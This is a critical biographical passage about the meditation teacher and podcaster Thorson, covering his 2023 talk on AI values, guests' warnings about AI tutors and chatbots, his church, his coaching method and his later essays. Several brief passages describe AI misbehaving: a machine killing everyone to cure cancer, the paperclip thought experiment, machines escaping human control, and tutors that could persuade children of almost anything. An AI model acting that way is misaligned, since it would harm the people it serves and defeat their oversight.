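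Scott pointed out that people fight wars over values, and asked whether anyone had a workable way to choose between them. Thorson, again following Stein, said that people need new forms of intimacy, meaning ways of being together that allow conversations from which agreement can grow. He did not expect agreement to come from a statement that everybody signs. He believes that people can learn to perceive goodness the way they learn to see truths in geometry, and that the body already recognises it. In his view, someone who has learned this doesn't need to win an argument. He therefore thought that people who aren't AI engineers should deepen their own humanity and help others to do the same, "a conversation at a time". He hoped that this would one day become a movement whose members knock on doors and ask people what it is like to be them. He was already planning a temporary church along these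 lines.

The argument relies heavily on the comparison with geometry, which is weak. Students of geometry can settle a disagreement with a proof, but Thorson gives no procedure for deciding between people who have spent decades training their moral perception, in monasteries among other places, and still disagree about what is good. His remedy, conversations between pairs of people, is also slow relative to his own timeline. If a company might build AGI within 10 to 20 years, and the first to do so sets the values, these conversations would have to spread very fast to reach the people who matter in time.

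Scott did not raise what is probably the strongest objection, that engineers can make AI safer without anyone agreeing on what to value. Getting a system to do what its operators intend, and to stop when they tell it to, is a different problem from choosing its aims. Nearly every moral and religious outlook also rejects Thorson's own worst case, so people can start working against it without any new agreement.

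Thorson came nearest to answering when Scott brought up Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that robots must never harm people. He replied that instructions are more complicated than that, and that a machine told to cure cancer without hurting anyone might kill everybody, since the dead don't get cancer. He called the example facile, but it does show how much an instruction leaves unsaid. In this case, though, everyone already agrees on the unsaid part. Engineers would struggle to convey that agreement to the machine, and new forms of intimacy would not obviously help them do it.

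Thorson made a better argument in a second remark, which drew on a well-known thought experiment where an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. He said that people already live in such a system, because the economy turns nature into money, and that AI would put that process "on steroids". He didn't want people to become more productive until they were clear about what was worth producing. This is a good reason to care about values as well as safety, since an obedient machine can serve a bad aim. However, it supports a narrower claim than the one he started with, because even if people without shared values may use safe machines badly, it doesn't follow that they can't make the machines safe. Thorson himself proposed requiring people to take a course on cognition and language before using a chatbot, a safeguard that doesn't depend on a shared view of the good.

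### Stein on tutors, Nephew on language models

Thorson was more worried about large language models than about AGI, because people were already using them. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies. On this subject, he could draw on two of his recent podcast guests.

Zak Stein had appeared on *Emerge* on 24 April 2023 in an episode called *AI Tutor Apocalypse*. According to the episode's notes, companies would deploy AI tutors within two to five years and radically change education. Thorson told Scott that one-to-one tutoring works better than any other kind of teaching, largely because of the relationship between teacher and pupil. Companies are therefore designing tutors that seem human, and wiser and more trustworthy than the real adults in a child's life. He said that a tutor that knows a child well enough can find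 the exact words to persuade them of almost anything. He also said that children who grow up this way may identify more with their tutors than with earlier generations of humans, and that the passing of culture from old to young then breaks down.

Stein did not want to ban the technology. Earlier that year, he had said on Singularity's *Transforming Education to Prevent Catastrophe* that AI tutoring would either save people or destroy them, and on *Emerge* he discussed how a well-designed system could help solve the metacrisis. Later, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era*, he gave a test for telling good tools from bad ones. As a dyslexic child he had a pocket spelling dictionary, which let him write words he had only heard and, he thinks, made him smarter. Satellite navigation gets drivers to the same place as a map but can leave them unable to find their way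 without it. A robot nanny might keep a toddler away from the stove and teach three languages, but Stein asks how that child, at eighteen, will relate to people raised by humans. He and Rutt also discussed age limits and tutors that don't imitate people. Regulators could adopt both without settling what education is for, so Stein's practical advice is a fairly good answer to the more pessimistic half of Thorson's argument.

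Stein and Thorson both spoke more confidently than the evidence warrants. Stein told Singularity's host that he didn't have the statistics on social media and adolescent health to hand. Thorson repeated to Scott his mentor's view that TikTok and similar services inflict "low-grade brain damage" on a whole culture, and added that most of the younger people he met seemed to have it.

Jill Nephew, a former engineer of AI algorithms, appeared on 20 May 2023 in an episode titled *Using ChatGPT is Like Eating Plastic for Your Cognition*. As Thorson relayed her argument, people use language to help each other make sense of a shared reality, and they instinctively trust anyone who talks fluently. A language model has no contact with that reality, but it sounds knowledgeable because its trainers rewarded it for doing so. A listener can "ground" a statement by checking it against experience or asking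 someone trustworthy, but asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer does neither. Nephew compared the result to a cult, whose members lose the ability to tell what is real, and thought AI could produce "supercults". She considered it most dangerous when people ask a model who they are and believe the reply.

Nephew also had a commercial interest, since her company, Inqwire, makes software meant to strengthen people's own sensemaking, and the episode ended with it. Her account of fluency and trust doesn't depend on that interest and remains a useful warning. The claim that a model's statements have no grounding is less convincing now. Thorson noted even then that engineers were connecting models to real-world data. When Stein spoke to Rutt, Rutt was using models to write computer code, which can be tested by running it, and to value two houses, which he thought they did better than the professional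 appraisers.

America reports that the former Google ethicist Timnit Gebru regards talk of future AI catastrophe as a distraction from harms already happening, such as racial discrimination and the exploitation of the workers behind the systems. Thorson's conversation with Scott also concerns the present, but it focuses on trust, attention and childhood attachment and doesn't mention the harms Gebru lists.

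Thorson remained open to some uses of the technology. Two months after Nephew's visit, he invited his old colleague Vince Horn to talk about an app that gives people an AI partner for "social meditation", in which meditators describe their experience aloud to each other. JonahW reports that Horn freely admitted the AI was second best to a human being. Thorson told Scott that when he spoke to someone on a video call, he could already "hold them in love", and that such tools served his love of God more as he clarified it.

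### The final episode

After the conversation with Weintraub on 27 April 2024, *Emerge* released no episodes for eight months. The final episode came out on 9 January 2025 and lasted nine minutes. Thorson wrote in its notes that "we've crossed some kind of threshold", and that the time for gathering ideas had given way to one for "deeper intimacy and action". He declared the show complete and directed listeners to his new writing on Substack and his coaching.

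In the passage James quotes from the recording, Thorson says "we are no longer gathering the network". So he did think *Emerge* had brought people together, which is the modest part of James's claim. His reason for stopping is a judgement about the times, which he presents as a feeling. It also follows from what he had told Scott eighteen months earlier. If people can settle what to value only by becoming closer to one another, another interview with a theorist won't help much.

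## Essays, coaching and retreats, 2023 to 2026

Thorson had been trying to create that closeness outside his podcast since at least 2023. He started a church and ran a retreat, but has kept up only one-to-one coaching and a newsletter.

### The Church of the Intimate Web

Manda Scott interviewed Thorson about AI on Accidental Gods in 2023. She said his new project, the Church of the Intimate Web, aimed to connect people with themselves and each other. Thorson set out the plan in the church's *Welcome to the Logos Garden*, a group of linked web pages that he called a very early draft.

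The Church's mission was to open the "Eye of Value" and bring about "The Intimate Web". The "Eye of Value" seems to mean the ability to perceive goodness directly, which he had compared to seeing truths in geometry. He hoped this would change the culture's values and resolve what he called a "Global Intimacy Disorder". Members would clarify what they desired, start gatherings that appealed to them, and offer good works.

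Several of the influences he credited came from *Emerge*, including Burbea's Soulmaking Dharma, the coach Steve March's "Unfoldment Method", and CosmoErotic Humanism, a philosophy that Zak Stein and others publish under the pen name David J. Temple. Thorson invited participants to email additions and revisions to the Church's practices and theology, so presumably he or someone close to him decided which to accept. Leaving out what happens when two members perceive goodness differently is an awkward gap in a project about how people come to agree on values.

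It is unclear who took part in the Church or how it ended. Thorson wrote of its "lifespan", so he never meant it to be permanent. He did not mention it among his continuing work when he closed the podcast in January 2025, so it had probably ended by then or become too small to advertise.

### The Anti-Fragile Heart Retreat

The retreat was a more conventional offer, a "Weeklong Unfolding Intensive" that Thorson announced on the *Emerge* feed for 7 to 12 July 2024 in the mountains of Asheville, North Carolina. He had advertised a retreat of the same name at the Monastic Academy the year before. According to the notes to a later interview, Audible's *The Journey from Avoidance to Deep Intimacy*, he lived at the academy for five years. Counting from 2019, he would have left in about 2024, which is consistent with the change of location.

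"Antifragile" is the essayist Nassim Taleb's word for things that gain from shocks. Thorson used it more loosely, for a heart "in touch with truth, beauty and goodness in each moment". The programme combined mindfulness, work with the body, "relational work and play" and unfoldment. He addressed it to change-makers, people in high-intensity fields or in the middle of a life transition, and anyone who wanted support amid personal or global crises. Thorson has since written that this kind of practice develops over months and years, so by his account a week could do little more than introduce it.

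### Where unfoldment comes from

Thorson calls his one-to-one guidance "unfoldment", a word that March, the founder of Aletheia Coaching, was already using on *Emerge* in 2022. Thorson is now a certified Aletheia coach. In that episode, March drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought modern technology trains people to see everything as a resource to use and improve. On this view, self-improvement applies the same attitude to oneself. March proposed starting from the question "What if we are already whole?" and letting a person's experience show itself, as a reader does with a poem.

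Thorson's other main source is attachment theory, the psychological study of how children who can rely on a caregiver grow up able to trust and explore. According to the Audible notes, he had a psychological breakdown and then discovered attachment work, including a protocol in which people imagine ideal parents. He had discussed attachment and spiritual awakening on *Emerge* with the psychologist and Buddhist teacher John Churchill. He now describes the aim of his work as "secure attachment with reality", a basic trust that lets a person meet whatever happens without becoming defensive.

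### How the work proceeds

Thorson gives the fullest account in *The Practice of Unconditional Relationship*, an essay in The Intimate Mirror that he wrote for his coaching clients. He describes the practice in general rather than a particular session, but the order of events is clear.

When a client arrives with anxiety, the coach asks them to turn towards it with curiosity, without trying to explain it or make it stop. Usually the client first goes numb, gets distracted or starts to analyse. Thorson regards these reactions as defences that once kept the person safe, and he thinks pushing past them is a mistake. The client instead gives the defence the same attention as the anxiety. When it "feels" understood, it softens and reveals what it was protecting. If that is another defence, the client repeats the process. Thorson compares these layers to an onion.

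Most clients want the anxiety to go away, which seems to break the rule against having an agenda. Thorson answers that this wish becomes the next thing to attend to. He describes a subtler version of the problem using a term from Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts. A "self-like part" tells the anxiety that it is welcome but privately expects it to calm down in return. The client can recognise such a part by a slight disappointment when nothing changes, or by a habit of checking whether the practice is working.

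This is one reason he recommends working with another person, who may notice the performance when the client can't. The other reason is that people learn what acceptance feels like by receiving it. If a coach meets a client's shame without trying to fix it, the client can gradually learn to do the same alone. Thorson says a therapist or a trusted friend can also do this.

He also lists ordinary occasions for the practice. Someone who can't make a decision might ask which part of themselves they have left out of it. Someone furious at a partner's remark can look at what it touched in them before arguing about it. Dreams and recurring distress are other starting points.

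### What he claims for it, and the evidence

Thorson claims that feelings people push away come back as symptoms and as patterns they can't control, and that accepting the feelings lets those patterns loosen. He describes change as mostly slow, with an occasional sudden reorganisation when a client reaches a "load-bearing" pattern. He says there is no endpoint, because new defences keep appearing. The Do Lectures make a stronger claim on his behalf, saying that people learn to cut through the noise of the mind "to lasting peace".

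Thorson cites no outcome studies for unfoldment. Its support consists of his own experience, praise from sympathetic hosts, and comments from readers, one of whom planned to send the essay to their own clients. They may well be right that it helps, but people tend to look for a coach when they feel bad, and many would feel better a few months later anyway. An attentive listener also helps people under almost any method. Finding out what unfoldment adds would require comparing Thorson's clients with similar people on a waiting list, or with people seeing a different kind of coach.

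The method also makes failure hard to notice. A client who checks whether it is working may be showing a self-like part, and one who feels worse may be going through a reorganisation, which Thorson says can feel like breakdown or breakthrough. Both probably do happen, but a client who is getting nowhere, or getting ill, would look much the same. Thorson advises continuing through such periods and trusting the mind to reorganise once it feels safe. He names no point at which a client should stop and see a doctor, which is surprising given his own breakdown. His advice not to force a way past defences is a partial safeguard.

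Thorson's larger claim is that the practice eventually reveals a "mysterious benevolence" moving everything a person is, and that reality, out of love, creates the situations people need in order to face what they have avoided. He says nobody has to take this on faith because practice makes it clear. But a person can learn that it is safe to feel grief without learning whether the world that caused it is kind. Thorson also cites the biologist Michael Levin's work on cancer, in which cells lose contact with the body's electrical signalling and pursue their own survival. That work is evidence about how cells coordinate, not evidence that the cosmos "longs" for wholeness.

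Thorson now says that people who drop their "defensive filters" begin to perceive a trustworthiness that was there all along. Burbea would have disagreed with this too, because he held that no way of looking gives access to a final reality, and Thorson treats undefended attention as an exception.

### *The Intimate Mirror*

Thorson's main public work is now the Substack newsletter where he published that essay. Reletter's directory entry for it, *The Intimate Mirror*, from about spring 2026, lists 56 issues and quotes his description of its subject as "meaning, transformation, intimacy and finding our religion in the age of Artificial Intelligence".

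The religious part of that description had developed over some time. In one of the last episodes of *Emerge*, Thorson talked to Jordan Hall about Hall's conversion to Christianity, which Hall would have thought impossible five years earlier. The essay on unconditional relationship uses Jesus, who sought out lepers and tax collectors, as a model for how to treat one's own shame. The topics of the Audible interview include "leaving Buddhism", what Buddhism lacks, and whether anyone gains by identifying as Buddhist or Christian. Thorson seems to be looking for a practice that draws on several traditions without joining one.

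### Scaling down the cliff

Early in 2025 he applied these ideas to politics. The Intimate Mirror's *Scaling Down the Cliff of Collapse* takes its title from Skinner Layne, a guest on his podcast. Layne said that people who see a collapse coming can climb down the cliff deliberately instead of going over it with everyone else. Thorson agrees that it is wise to depend less on fragile supply chains, but he is more concerned with what he calls the interior dimension of collapse.

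Thorson writes that since Donald Trump's election victory he had talked to many people who were too depressed and frightened to function. He compares their state to "freeze", the shutdown that trauma researchers describe in people facing an overwhelming threat. In his view, their worldview had collapsed. They had mistaken it for the world itself, and it had stopped making sense. He argues that such beliefs are failing faster than material systems in the United States because the country is so rich.

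His remedy is well-being that does not depend on conditions. He says he has spent twenty years deconditioning his mind through spiritual practice, so events like Trump's victory don't threaten his stability or joy. He says he and his friends feel more creative than ever, though not because they agree with Trump.

This is weaker evidence than he takes it to be. Thorson had friends he loved and work he found meaningful, and to show that his well-being didn't depend on these conditions, he would have to lose them and stay well. It is quite plausible that practice can stop bad news from disabling someone whose own life is still largely intact, and this more modest claim would be enough for the essay.

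Thorson exempts people who face direct, material threats to their safety, which answers the complaint that he is telling vulnerable people to meditate. He says the right response for them is focused action and protection, and that there is a wide range of legitimate worry between their situation and that of people who are only frightened. He wants the frightened to recover, in part so that they can help those in danger.

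He then undercuts this with his main example. He imagines a government official objecting that the bureaucracy no longer wants them, and that they have a family and a house in Washington. Thorson concedes that this is really hard, then replies, "But you made those choices." He argues that the official chose a path that depended on "a system of delusion" and is now inheriting the results. He considers this an empowering position.

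Someone who is losing the income that supports a family faces a material threat, so this official arguably belongs among the people he has just exempted. The charge of delusion is also too broad. Government employees inspect food and forecast the weather, and a person can take such a job for good reasons without believing the institution will last forever. Choosing a career means accepting some risk, but it doesn't make the employee responsible for what a later government does.

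Thorson relies here on the Buddhist teaching that people are the heirs of their actions. But in one early discourse, the Buddha says that those who blame everything on past deeds go too far, and he lists illness, the weather and assault among the other causes of what people feel.

A few paragraphs later Thorson writes that it is "no individual's fault" if they are in this ideological prison. Perhaps he means that people chose their careers but not the worldview that made those careers look safe, in which case the choice was less free than he first suggested. He could drop the accusation without losing anything, because a dismissed official can decide well what to do next whether or not choosing that career was a mistake.

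He ends the essay by offering one-to-one guidance to readers it resonates with. This gives him a commercial interest in the diagnosis, though there is nothing improper about a coach advertising in his own newsletter.

### AI and the essays of 2026

Thorson was wary of language models in 2023, but by about April 2025 he was writing about a use he liked. Bored Reading, a site that collects newsletter posts, lists his essay "AI as a Mirror for Embodied Thinking", subtitled "How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Articulate Implicit Knowledge". Presumably the idea is that a person who senses something but can't yet say it can find the words by talking with a chatbot. This is close to what his guest Jill Nephew had considered most dangerous, asking a model who you are and believing the reply. The two need not be the same, since someone trying to express a feeling can reject words that don't fit,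 but a fluent description of one's own feelings may be especially hard to reject.

About a year later he published "The Human Alignment Problem", whose title repeats a phrase from the interview with Scott. According to Reletter, it begins with a tweet by the writer Nat Eliason, who said that the limiting factor with AI was no longer intelligence "but desire". Desire was already a theme of Thorson's, since the Church had asked its members to clarify their desires.

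Thorson's view of people seems to have changed very little since 2023. He still thinks that they don't know what they want, and that AI makes this urgent. But he now writes about a different part of AI. He and Scott discussed at length machines that might escape human control, while Eliason's remark concerns someone who already has a capable tool and has to decide what to do with it. These are separate problems, because someone who knew exactly what they wanted would still be in trouble if the machine did something else. As far as the published summaries show, Thorson has not withdrawn his earlier fears.

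Two other essays from the same weeks begin with individual lives. In the summary of "The End of Hoop Jumping", Thorson says that he never had the capacity to see a hoop and jump through it. He says he was terrible at school, stopped functioning in offices, and dropped out of conventional life to spend six years in a monastery. The Audible notes list five years at the Academy. His account of his education is also harsher than the one in his college magazine, which described him as a philosophy student on the debate team.

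Thorson begins "Beyond the Maps" with a Harvard-trained coach he heard on the *Coaches Rising* podcast. She was describing her clients in terms of adult development theory, the idea that adults can move through stages of increasingly complex thinking. He calls her clearly intelligent and well-intentioned, but his title suggests that he goes on to question her approach. If he does distrust such maps of development, that would be a change, because he designed the curriculum at a monastery whose main text is a map of stages.

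### Interviews and other appearances

Since *Emerge* ended, Thorson has mostly appeared as a podcast guest. The Audible notes link to a conversation about secure attachment on *Meta-Game* and one about different styles of Western Buddhism on *Buddhist Geeks*, his former employer. In the interview, he reflected on a Harvard conference called "Human Transformation in a Time of Meta-Crisis", though it is unclear whether he spoke there.

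His most recent dated appearance was on Do Radio from 22 to 28 June 2026, as a guest on Ian Laming's programme *Being Well*. The Do Lectures wrote in their announcement that he had come out of "one of those 75 silent retreats" during the pandemic. It was one retreat, which he had said lasted 75 days. The slip is harmless, but it comes directly after the figure of 20,000 hours of meditation in the same biography.
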